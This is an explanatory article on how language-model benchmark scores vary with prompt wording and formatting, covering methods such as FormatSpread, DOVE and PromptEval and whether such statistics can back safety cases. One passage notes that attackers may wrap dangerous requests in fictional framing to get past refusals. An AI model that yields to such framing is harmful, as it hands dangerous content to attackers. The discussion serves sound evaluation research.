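# Measuring how language models vary with prompt wording, and whether the statistics can serve as safety evidence

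## What prompt sensitivity is and why one score can mislead

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to answer differently when the wording or layout of a request changes but its meaning does not. A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and usually publish a single score for each model, the percentage of questions it answered correctly. That score depends partly on how the testers phrased the questions. This is a nuisance for someone choosing between two models, but a more serious problem for someone offering the score as evidence that a model is safe, because users will phrase their requests in their own ways.

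### One question in three wordings

Take a small arithmetic problem about a train. A tester could put it to a model in any of these forms:

1. *Problem: A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey? Solution:*
2. *problem A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey? solution*
3. *Work this out and reply with the answer only. A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45. How long is the journey?*

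The two sentences about the train are the item, which is the test question without the instructions around it. The rest is the instruction template. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), which calls for testing models on many templates instead of one, defines a template as a text with placeholders for the test material. Each of the three forms is a prompt variant. All three have the same answer, 2 hours 35 minutes, and contain both times needed to work it out. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as preserving meaning if the expected answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost, so even a prompt full of typing errors can qualify.

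To get a benchmark score, the tester puts every item into the same template, sends the prompts, marks the answers and takes the average. If $Y_i(t)$ is 1 when the model gets item $i$ right under template $t$, and 0 otherwise, the score on $n$ items is

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i(t).$$

Readers often cannot tell which template $t$ produced a published score. Mizrahi and colleagues list LLaMA, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini among the models whose developers did not disclose their templates.

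Suppose a model scores 70% on 1,000 items with one wording of the prompt, 63% with a second and 74% with a third. If a tester used only the first wording, the usual formula, $\sqrt{0.7\times0.3/1000}$, would give a standard error of about 1.4 points and a 95% interval from roughly 67% to 73%. Both of the other scores fall outside that interval, because the formula estimates only how much the score would vary with other items of the same kind, not with other wordings. The choice of wording can also change how models rank. A rival model that scored 72% with the first wording and 69% with the third would beat this model on the first and lose to it on the third.

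Equal scores can also hide changes in which items a model gets right. Two templates that each score 70% on 1,000 items may share as few as 400 correct items, so up to 600 could switch between right and wrong without changing the score. Such switching is common in practice. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found with four models that a single template is rarely the best or worst for every item.

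### When the wording stays the same

Answers can also differ when the tester sends exactly the same prompt twice. This is run-to-run variation, and most of it is deliberate. At each step the model computes a number $z_i$ for every token that could come next, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

It then samples the next token from those probabilities. A high temperature $T$ makes the probabilities more even, and as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. So at temperature 0, the same prompt should give the same answer every time.

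A language model often gives different responses to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025), Horace He and colleagues sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model, at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City".

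This happens because computers round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, 0.1 plus 10²⁰ minus 10²⁰ comes to 0 from left to right, but to 0.1 if the subtraction comes first. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds the numbers for each request. The server's load therefore affects the last digits of $z_i$, which is enough to change the choice between two nearly equal tokens, and the texts differ from then on. When He and colleagues fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 texts came out identical. The fix slowed the system down (a trial job with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26), and only the server's operator can apply it. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that results at temperature 0 "will not be fully deterministic".

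Some models do not offer the setting. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 is one of them, and ran the same task on it three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid results changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. *M-GATE* (2026) cites earlier work that found larger shifts, with reruns changing accuracy by a few points. The changes were largest for models that write out long chains of reasoning, where an early difference can grow over more steps.

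A perfectly repeatable score can still be an imprecise estimate. *GYROval* recounts a warning about this from Evan Miller, who has written on error bars for model tests. In his true/false example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raises the variance of the estimate from 1/12 to 1/4. Those figures fit a model whose chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. At temperature 1, the tester can ask each item many times and average the results, which leaves only the variance between items, 1/12. At temperature 0, the model gets each item either always right or always wrong, so the variance between items rises to 1/4 and asking again does not reduce it.

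Anyone who wants to measure the effect of wording has to separate it from the variation that occurs when the same prompt is rerun. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured both at temperature 0 in two small models. With identical prompts, the fraction of distinct texts among repeated runs was about 0.24 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.09 for llama3.1-8b; with altered prompts, it was 0.57 and 0.27. These figures count different texts, many of which may be equally correct. A tester who tries each wording once and sees a new answer cannot tell whether the wording or run-to-run variation caused it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats rerunning a template as a test of whether the computation is repeatable, and changing the template as a test of whether the measurement is robust.

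### How the problem became known

Practitioners shared anecdotes about prompt formatting before anyone measured its effects systematically. In June 2023, Armen Aghajanyan wrote on Twitter that an internal model gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when the answer options read "(A)" instead of "A". That October, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published a large study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which tested LLaMA-2 in three sizes, Falcon-7B with and without extra training to follow instructions, and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Newer models have long since replaced all of these, so the numbers below are historical.

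Sclar and colleagues left the words alone and changed only the format. They wrote a grammar in which a format consists of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Further rules govern capitals, the spacing between fields and the numbering of options. The first two wordings of the train problem would count as equivalent formats under this scheme; the third would not, because it brings in new words. For equivalent formats $p_1,\dots,p_n$, a dataset $D$ and a measure of performance $m$, they defined the spread as

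$$\max_i m(p_i,D)-\min_i m(p_i,D).$$

Testing every format on every item would take too much computation, so their procedure, FormatSpread, uses the results so far to choose which format to test next. It keeps a probability distribution over each format's accuracy. In each round it draws one value from every distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new items, and updates that format's distribution. Half of the tests go to finding the best format in this way, and the other half to finding the worst. With 320 formats and 51,200 single-item tests, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread, whereas dividing the tests evenly among the formats came within 4.

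The paper's best-known result is a spread of up to 76 accuracy points for LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread over 53 tasks, with ten random formats each, was 7.5 points, which is closer to what a tester would typically have seen. Ten formats understate the spread, however, because the gap between the best and worst scores can grow but not shrink as more formats are tested. With 320 formats, the median spread was 17.1 points for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, whose largest spread was 56 points.

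One task asked which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contained. The model's accuracy was 4.3% when the prompt had a colon after "passage" and another after "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing would give about 25%, so missing knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the low score. The colons seem to have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

Significance tests did not prevent misleading comparisons between models either. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, a second format reversed the order by at least 2 points about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. The effect of changing the format was also hard to predict. If small edits changed accuracy smoothly, two edits in a row should often move it in the same direction, but they did so about a third of the time,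 as they would by chance.

A score from a single prompt format can mislead when it is used to support a general claim about what a model can do. Sclar and colleagues did not conclude that every test needs many formats. Building a product around one fixed template is legitimate if the developer finds that it works well enough.

Models newer than LLaMA-2 are still sensitive to prompt wording. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and several Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each type of change, they took the most harmful one and averaged the loss over the benchmarks. Typing errors, odd spacing and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by up to 6.5 points, and paraphrases lowered it by only 0.4. For GPT-5, which they ran with minimal reasoning, the losses were 9.3 and 5.7. Among the six models with freely downloadable weights,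 a single change of this kind altered the ranking in 63% of cases. The researchers ran each prompt once and acknowledge that some of the differences may be run-to-run variation. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports a much larger gap for Qwen3-32B, which scored 34.8% on a set of maths problems with one wording and 51.4% with another. These results do not settle how the models of late 2026 behave.

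### What a safety case asks for

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, takes its definition from the UK Ministry of Defence's Standard 00-56, which requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". The practice is older than the standard, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

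*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The scope states the system, setting and assumptions for which the case holds. The evidence can include test results with the method and scripts behind them, reports by outsiders who tried to make the system misbehave, expert consultations, and forecasts of how later improvements might change what the system can do. The argument explains why this evidence is enough to meet the objective, and the system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds.

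A test score supports a safety claim only if an argument connects the two. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published scheme for omitting that argument and linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Prompt sensitivity shows how much can go wrong without it. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to do the dangerous thing. If the model solves 4% of a set of hacking tasks under one template, that argument holds only if no other reasonable template would raise the figure to 83%. The highest score across wordings therefore matters most for a claim of inability, while the lowest matters most for a claim that a safeguard works. Safety tests may not vary as widely as the stereotype task did. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the evidence from ordinary benchmarks as a reason to check safety tests for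 the same effect, not as proof that it occurs there.

### The comparison with steel

Engineers also have to deal with scatter, since two samples of steel made to the same specification break at somewhat different loads. They test many samples, measure how widely the strengths vary, and design for a strength that nearly all of the material will exceed. For large aircraft, the eCFR's *Material strength properties and material design values*, a section of the US federal regulations, requires enough tests to set design values "on a statistical basis". Could measured scatter over prompt variants be used in a similar way for a language model?

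This approach is appealing because nobody has to eliminate the variation or explain why one sample broke before another. A developer would measure how much results vary with wording and claim only what holds for nearly all wordings. But aircraft certification relies on more than strength statistics. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because the test planes stayed in the air. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety, argues that model evaluation has not yet moved from exploratory research to rigorous standards, as other engineering fields have, and that its results cannot support high-stakes decisions until it does. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, writing for the AI Security Institute in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, concede that nobody can yet write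 a full and correct safety case for frontier AI systems, partly because nobody knows how far evaluation results generalise.

The comparison combines three questions that need separate answers. The first is how large the variation is. This can be measured, and the answer depends on the model, the benchmark and the kind of change. Even for the same Claude model, the figure was 0.4 points in one case and 6.5 in another.

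A single score also doesn't show why a model's results vary with wording, and two models with the same spread can need quite different fixes. In the tests on maths problems, 43.8% of the smaller Qwen3-8B's outputs under one wording only repeated the prompt's template. A low score with that cause tells us little about the model's mathematical ability, and a better template might fix it quickly.

A 2-point spread in scores across ten prompt formats describes only those ten formats. To draw conclusions about the wordings users will send, a developer has to state what those wordings are and show that the ten formats resemble them.

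## Which population of prompts the statistics describe

An average score over many prompt variants depends on which variants the tester collected. Let $P(t)$ be the share of a population of prompts that has wording $t$, and $S(t)$ the model's score with that wording. The average over the population is

$$\mu_P=\sum_t P(t)\,S(t),$$

so different shares give a different average, even for the same model. Suppose a model scores 80% on punctuated prompts and 60% on unpunctuated ones, and 30% of its users leave the punctuation out. The average over users' prompts is 74%. A tester who tries 10,000 punctuated rewrites will get 80%, with a very narrow margin of error, and trying more of them will not close the 6-point gap. The same goes for a quantile, such as the score that 95% of prompts exceed, and for an upper bound on how often the model fails.

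### Four populations

Researchers who vary prompts work with four populations. The train problem looks different in each.

| Population | Train problem | What a statistic over it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrites of the instruction template | "Problem: … Solution:" becomes "Work this out and reply with the answer only"; the sentences about the train stay the same | How far a benchmark score depends on the tester's instructions |
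| Paraphrases of each item | "A train that departs at 14:10 gets in at 16:45. What is the travel time?" | How far the answers depend on the phrasing of the question itself |
| Wordings that real users produce | "train 1410 to 1645 how long" | How often the model fails in use |
| Inputs chosen by someone seeking failure | Whichever wording gave a wrong answer after many attempts | How hard the model is to break, given that person's skill and budget |

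A new template changes every prompt in the benchmark at once, so if the model handles it badly, the overall score can drop. With separate paraphrases of 1,000 items, some paraphrases will help and others will hurt, and much of this cancels out in the overall score.

Someone trying to make a model fail chooses prompts deliberately, not at random. If one wording in 1,000 makes a model reveal something dangerous, users who choose among the 1,000 at random will hit it 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who can try them all is certain to find it. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) say that engineers can study reliability in a benign setting, whereas a claim about security needs an explicit account of the attacker.

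Developers search for failures in their own systems too. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) calls this debug testing, which favours hard or suspicious cases, and contrasts it with acceptance testing, which treats the system as if it were already in use. If a debug test finds 50 failures in 100 prompts, users will not necessarily see the model fail half the time. A tester who knows how often each prompt occurs in use and in the test can correct for this by weighting each result by the first frequency divided by the second.

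### How researchers make variants and check them

Writing thousands of variants by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. Mizrahi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the original templates for two benchmarks, LMentry (simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter) and BIG-bench Hard (more difficult problems). They had it rephrase a template directly, or describe the task and then write new templates from the description, in either one request or three.

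An annotator read all 5,044 results and judged 90% of the LMentry templates and 84% of the BIG-bench Hard templates valid. For LMentry, 96% were valid when the model described the task and wrote the templates in one request, and 79% when it used three requests. People don't always agree on whether an instruction still asks for the same thing. A second annotator checked 375 of the templates, and on BIG-bench Hard the two annotators agreed 91.6% of the time. Two people who each approve about 91% of templates would agree 83% of the time by chance, so Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was only 0.49.

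Removing the invalid templates hardly changed how the models ranked, and Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that testers may not need to check templates by hand. That may be true for rankings, but skipping the check is riskier for a safety claim about the worst few percent of prompts, because most of those prompts could come from the invalid 10% to 16% of templates.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, automated the check. They had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, each time with a hint such as "casual" or an instruction to reorder the clauses. Every paraphrase then had to pass three tests:

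1. The number of words it shares with the original, divided by the length of the shorter text, is below 0.8. This removes near-copies.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, now acting as an LLM judge, answers "yes" when asked whether the two questions have the same meaning.
3. A smaller model, trained to recognise when one text follows from another, gives a score of at least 0.75 in both directions.

The last test needs to check implication in both directions, because a one-way test could accept a paraphrase that had lost information. For example, "A train leaves at 14:10 and arrives at 16:45" implies "a train arrives at 16:45", but the second sentence, which omits the departure time, doesn't imply the first.

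Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the benchmark. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, requiring approval from a second judge model raised the agreement from 92.4% to about 97.7%. It also reduced the average number of paraphrases per question from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini, so the choice of judge partly determines which prompts the statistics describe.

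Another common check compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the content of a text. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rewrites by Claude 3 Opus had an average similarity of 0.93, well above the usual cut-off of 0.80. Annotators who judged whether the prompts set the same task gave them 76 out of 100. The two scales are not directly comparable, but a high similarity score doesn't guarantee that people will think two prompts set the same task. *Say It Another Way* (2025) controls the rewrites more tightly by requesting one type of change at a time, such as changing prepositions without replacing other words with synonyms, so the tester at least knows what varied.

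A model can also refuse to paraphrase. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports 31 refusals among 53,966 questions, typically because of explicit language or content that triggered the model's safety training. That loss is negligible for a general benchmark, but a large share of the items in a safety benchmark might trigger refusals, and the statistics would then exclude the requests that matter most.

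### Why model-written paraphrases are tidier than users' prompts

Faghih and colleagues told the model to keep its paraphrases "natural and fluent" and to put each on a single line, but users don't always write that way. *TRACER* (2026), a study of simulated customers, found that typos, fillers and unfinished sentences are common in real service chats and often missing from model-written text. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 29% of human messages were short, compared with 1% of those GPT-4o wrote in the role of a customer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found expressions such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of simulated users' messages and 19.9% of real users'. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports that real customers are also more direct and emotional, and often confrontational when a service has failed them.

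This evidence is indirect, because playing a customer is a different task from paraphrasing a question. *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment* (2025) gives more direct evidence by comparing 12 prompts written by people with 12 written by models for the same task. The people's wording varied more, though the sample is small.

Faghih and colleagues consider their paraphrases a conservative lower bound on how much real prompts vary, and expect real prompts to make models at least as inconsistent. This is plausible, since in tests by Romanou and colleagues, typing errors and similar changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score far more than paraphrases did. But the effect on users also depends on how common the errors are. *WaLLM* (2025), a study of a chatbot on WhatsApp, found spelling errors in 9% of free-form queries. If spelling errors lowered a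 query's expected score by 6.5 points, the average over all free-form queries would fall by only about 0.6 points.

The obvious remedy is to sample from logs of real conversations. The largest public log is WildChat, which *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes as containing 1,039,785 conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 1, 2024, mostly with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. People may well write differently to the models of late 2026. The study used only English conversations and left out those with labels such as "adversarial" or "explicit". This selection makes sense for studying ordinary use, but a safety test would need some of the conversations it removed.

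### DOVE

Small edits and formatting changes can be combined in many ways, and testing them one at a time misses how they interact. *DOVE* (Habba, Arviv and colleagues, 2025) jointly varied five features of multiple-choice prompts: six sets of answer labels, seven separators between answers, six answer orders, 13 wordings of the instructions, and the presence or absence of worked examples. This produced 6,552 variants of each item, compared with only 30 if each feature had been changed separately from a starting prompt.

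The researchers applied these variants to 7,800 items from 78 datasets and published more than 250 million outputs. They used open models from the Llama, OLMo and Mistral families with at most 8 billion parameters, because running commercial models at this scale would have cost too much and their providers may alter prompts in undisclosed ways.

Habba and colleagues isolated the effect of one feature by averaging accuracy over all settings of the others. Measured this way, the wording of the instructions still made an 8-point difference for Mistral. The models also preferred different formats. OLMo did best with Greek letters as labels, which came third for Mistral, so a benchmark designer can't pick one format that suits every model. Adding worked examples narrowed the range of scores, but it stayed above 20 points on every dataset in the comparison. Models answered some items correctly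 under every variant and others under none. An item that a model gets wrong in 6,552 forms is probably too hard for it, which no single prompt could have shown.

OLMo's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ranged from 1% to 99%. A tendency to pick answers by their position could account for much of this range, because some of DOVE's orderings always put the correct answer first and others always put it last. A model that always picks the first option would score 100% on the former and 0% on the latter, regardless of the questions.

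An average over DOVE also weights all 6,552 combinations equally, including those that label the answers with keyboard symbols such as "$" and "!". The average therefore describes the grid that the researchers built, which few users' prompts resemble.

### Exchangeability and the operational profile

Two ideas help in deciding what a population should contain. One is exchangeability. A set of scores is exchangeable if its joint probability stays the same however one reorders the prompts:

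$$\Pr(S_1,\dots,S_k)=\Pr(S_{\pi(1)},\dots,S_{\pi(k)})\quad\text{for every reordering }\pi.$$

In practice, this means a tester who hasn't yet seen the scores has no reason to treat one variant differently from another. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) takes this to require that all variants measure the same thing and share the same task, benchmark content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method.

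Messing excluded one of five variants of the instructions for MMLU because its answer format differed. The other four gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%. The excluded variant left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses ran on until the software cut them off. Counting these as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance in the average score from 2.7% to 70%. A rule for excluding variants has to concern the prompt and not the result, since a tester who drops variants on which the model did badly can make any model look stable.

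The other idea is the operational profile, which adds frequencies. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, defined it as a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For language models, Zhao separates how often people make a request from how they word it. The probability of failure for a group of users $u$ is then

$$p_u=\sum_d P_u(d)\sum_x K_u(x\mid d)\,F(x),$$

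where $P_u(d)$ is the share of requests that ask for task $d$, $K_u(x\mid d)$ is the share of those that use wording $x$, and $F(x)$ is the probability that the model fails on that wording. A typical benchmark fills in $P_u$ with its own items and $K_u$ with one template.

Both sets of frequencies can change the result. In an example Zhao cites from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user who sends four of the easier tasks for every harder one would see about 84% success, and a user with the opposite mix would see about 62%. Zhao also cites a study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The risk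 to ordinary users similarly depends on how often they write harmful wordings, not on how many exist.

### Three hard cases

In tests by Mizrahi and colleagues, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in "Write a word that excludes the letter…" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large, an older Google model, by an average of 28 points. The same edit raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL, which is nearly four times as large, by 46 points. Both versions ask for the same words and are scored identically, so they are exchangeable by Messing's criteria, and the difference is real prompt sensitivity. But the overlap filter of Faghih and colleagues would discard this edit, because seven of the eight words stay the same. How often each wording occurs in use (the operational profile) depends on the product. If the developer has fixed "excludes" in the template, "lacks" has a frequency of zero. If users type the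 instruction themselves, someone has to find out how often they choose each word.

Typos belong in the operational profile of any system that people type into, but it is less clear whether prompts with typos are exchangeable with clean ones. Misspelling "journey" as "jurney" leaves the correct answer unchanged, but turning 16:45 into 16:54 changes it. Messing's criteria would rule out any typo inside the item, because they hold the benchmark content constant, while the looser definition of Romanou and colleagues allows typos that leave the needed information intact. It is therefore sensible to report prompts with typos as a separate population. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reported them separately, with up to 16 altered tokens per prompt, and found that larger models kept more of their accuracy. However, it tested each model only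 on items that the model had answered correctly without typos, so accuracy started at 100% and could only fall. Its figures therefore overstate the net loss on a benchmark where a typo might also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

A hypothetical framing ("Suppose a character in a novel catches a train at 14:10…") doesn't change what counts as a good response to the train problem, but it may for a dangerous request. If the scoring rules treat working instructions for a weapon as harmful even in fiction, the plain and fictional requests test the same safeguard, and a model that refuses only the plain one has failed. If the rules allow some detail in a story, the two requests need separate tests. How often the framing occurs is just as hard to settle. Novelists occasionally send such requests, so they get a small weight in the profile of ordinary users, but someone trying to get past a refusal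 will use the framing on purpose, as often as it works.

### Thirty rewrites of one prompt

Suppose a tester writes one seed prompt and has a model rewrite it 30 times. If the seed gives an order instead of asking a question, or puts the answer options before the problem, most of the rewrites probably will too. If this shared feature lowers the tested model's score by 5 points, all 30 scores will be about 5 points too low. Averaging the scores doesn't remove the error, and the error doesn't show up in the spread among them. Prompts written by 30 people working separately would have different quirks, so the errors would partly cancel.

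The 30 rewrites may be independent draws from the rewrites that this model would produce from this seed. They are not independent draws from the wider population of all the ways of setting the task, and they carry less information about that wider population than 30 unrelated prompts would. Much larger collections have the same problem. A single model wrote all 2,209 of Mizrahi and colleagues' valid BIG-bench Hard templates, which derive from 15 originals, one for each task.

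Statisticians can widen the margin of error to allow for groups of related observations, as Evan Miller recommends for related benchmark items. But this requires several groups, and all the rewrites of one seed prompt form a single group. A tester with only one seed prompt therefore cannot estimate how much the score would change with another, however many rewrites the model produces.

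## Reporting a distribution of scores instead of one score

A tester who runs a benchmark with 40 instruction templates gets 40 scores for each model. These scores make up the model's performance distribution, the spread of its score over a population of prompt variants. Most readers will want one or two numbers that summarise it, and the right ones depend on their decision. For example, a company that writes its own template can pick the one that works best, but if its customers write the prompts, it has to worry about the ones that work badly.

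### How far the ranking depends on the template

Mizrahi and colleagues made the first large-scale case for reporting a distribution of scores in 2024. Their study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million test instances (one model answering one item under one template). Developers have long since replaced all 20 models. Sixteen were open models with 80 million to 15 billion parameters. The other four were OpenAI models, which the study included only in a small side test because running them at full scale would have cost too much.

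Each template puts the models in an order, and Kendall's $W$ measures how well the orders agree. For $m$ templates and $n$ models,

$$W=\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)\,m^2}\,\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of the ranks that model $i$ gets from all the templates and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. If two templates both rank three models 1, 2, 3, the sums are 2, 4 and 6, and $W$ is 1. If one of the templates reverses the order, every sum is 4 and $W$ is 0.

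$W$ lay between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. Large reversals still occurred on the BIG-bench Hard tasks. T0pp, a model with 11 billion parameters, ranked first of 11 models on one of them with one template and ninth with another. Mizrahi and colleagues also ran a Friedman test, which checks whether the templates' results differ by more than chance would produce, and found significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks. For the remaining 14 tasks, from BIG-bench Lite, they used 7 to 12 human-written templates per task and found significant differences on half of the tasks.

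Rankings can exaggerate the effect of prompt wording because they don't show how far apart the models' scores are. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts that ranged from generic to specific. A typical model's overall score varied by 0.034 between prompts, about 14% of the 0.242 gap between the best and worst models. Yet some models moved by up to 7 places, because many in the middle of the ranking had nearly equal scores. Readers who see the scores can tell these shifts from real reversals.

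### Maximum, average and combined scores

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that no single summary suits everyone, and they define four. Let $S(t)$ be the model's score with template $t$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\mathcal T$ be the set of templates:

$$\text{MaxP}=\max_{t\in\mathcal T}S(t),\qquad \text{AvgP}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}S(t),$$

$$\text{Sat}=1-(\text{MaxP}-\text{AvgP}),\qquad \text{CPS}=\text{Sat}\times\text{MaxP}.$$

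The maximum, MaxP, is for developers who are building one product and can use one fixed template. The average, AvgP, is for companies that train language models, and Mizrahi and colleagues think these companies should report it as standard practice. Saturation, Sat, measures how close the average is to the maximum. It means little alone, because a model that scores 5% with every template has a perfect saturation of 1. The combined performance score, CPS, therefore multiplies saturation by the maximum. CPS is for choosing a model for a platform with many uses, such as a chatbot, where the model has to be capable and also handle whatever users type.

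The choice of statistic can change the verdict on a model. In a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, 0.74, but averaged only 0.17 and 0.15. This gives Falcon a saturation of 0.43 and a combined score of 0.32. A developer with a fixed, well-chosen template could use either model for this task, but one who let users phrase the request would usually get much worse results.

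The combined score also has a weakness, because two different models can get the same score. A model with a maximum of 0.9 and an average of 0.6 gets 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and a model with a maximum of 0.7 and the same average gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The first would be much better for a product with a fixed template and the second is probably steadier, so it makes sense to publish the maximum and the average next to the combined score.

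A maximum is also easy to inflate by accident. Suppose 240 templates all have a true accuracy of 50%, and a tester tries each on its own random sample of 100 items. The best template will score about 64% by luck. For this reason, Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to check the winning template on new items.

Published scores may already contain some of this luck. In the side test on OpenAI's models, the benchmark's original templates beat the estimated average over all paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) found a similar pattern in six small models that produce embeddings for search and sorting. Across about 40 prompts on each of 11 datasets, most of the models had published scores above the median across prompts. Some scores were below it because the default prompt was unusually bad. One model rose from fifth place to third when it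 alone used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Scores can be inflated this way without cheating, because a developer may simply report the prompt that worked best during development.

### PromptEval: a whole distribution from a few tests

Testing every combination of template and item takes a lot of compute. MMLU has about 14,000 items, so 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers from each model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes PromptEval, a four-step method that tests a small part of these combinations and estimates the results for the rest.

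1. **Choose the tests.** The program picks a template from those with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with an item from those with the fewest tests. It repeats this until the budget runs out, so the tests are spread evenly over templates and items.
2. **Fit a model of the results.** PromptEval assumes that template $i$ leads to a right answer on item $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}},$$

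where $\theta_i$ describes how well the template works and $\beta_j$ how hard the item is. A template with $\theta=1$ has a 73% chance on an item with $\beta=0$ and a 27% chance on one with $\beta=2$. The program chooses the values that make the observed results most likely.

3. **Fill in the grid.** For each template, it adds up the actual results on the tested items and the estimated probabilities on the others, then divides by the number of items $J$:

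$$\hat S_i=\frac{1}{J}\Big(\sum_{j\ \text{tested}}Y_{ij}+\sum_{j\ \text{untested}}\hat p_{ij}\Big).$$

4. **Read off the quantiles.** It sorts the estimated scores. The quantile $Q(p)$ is the lowest score $x$ for which at least a share $p$ of the templates score $x$ or less. With 100 templates, the 5th percentile is the fifth-lowest score.

The formula in step 2 comes from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who have answered different questions. Here the templates take the place of the students. For example, with 175 templates and a budget of 200 tests on a BIG-bench Hard task, each template gets only one or two items. A plain average would give each template 0%, 50% or 100%, and the distribution would look far too wide. PromptEval uses the results from all templates to estimate how hard each item is, so a template loses little credit for failing an item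 that almost every other template fails.

The program can also calculate each $\theta_i$ from features of the template, such as the number of colons and line breaks, or from an embedding reduced to 25 numbers, instead of estimating each $\theta_i$ separately. A result for one template then also affects the estimates for similar templates.

Maia Polo and colleagues checked the estimates against complete grids for MMLU, BIG-bench Hard and LMentry. Even the simplest version of the method did much better than plain averaging, and the versions with template features did best. On BIG-bench Hard, 200 tests were usually enough to estimate the median accurately. That is about 1.15% of the grid for one task, or as many tests as evaluating two templates in full. The extreme quantiles were harder to estimate and needed more tests. Overall, the researchers say a good estimate takes as much testing as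 two to four single-template evaluations. The advantage over plain averaging shrank when they kept only a fifth of the templates.

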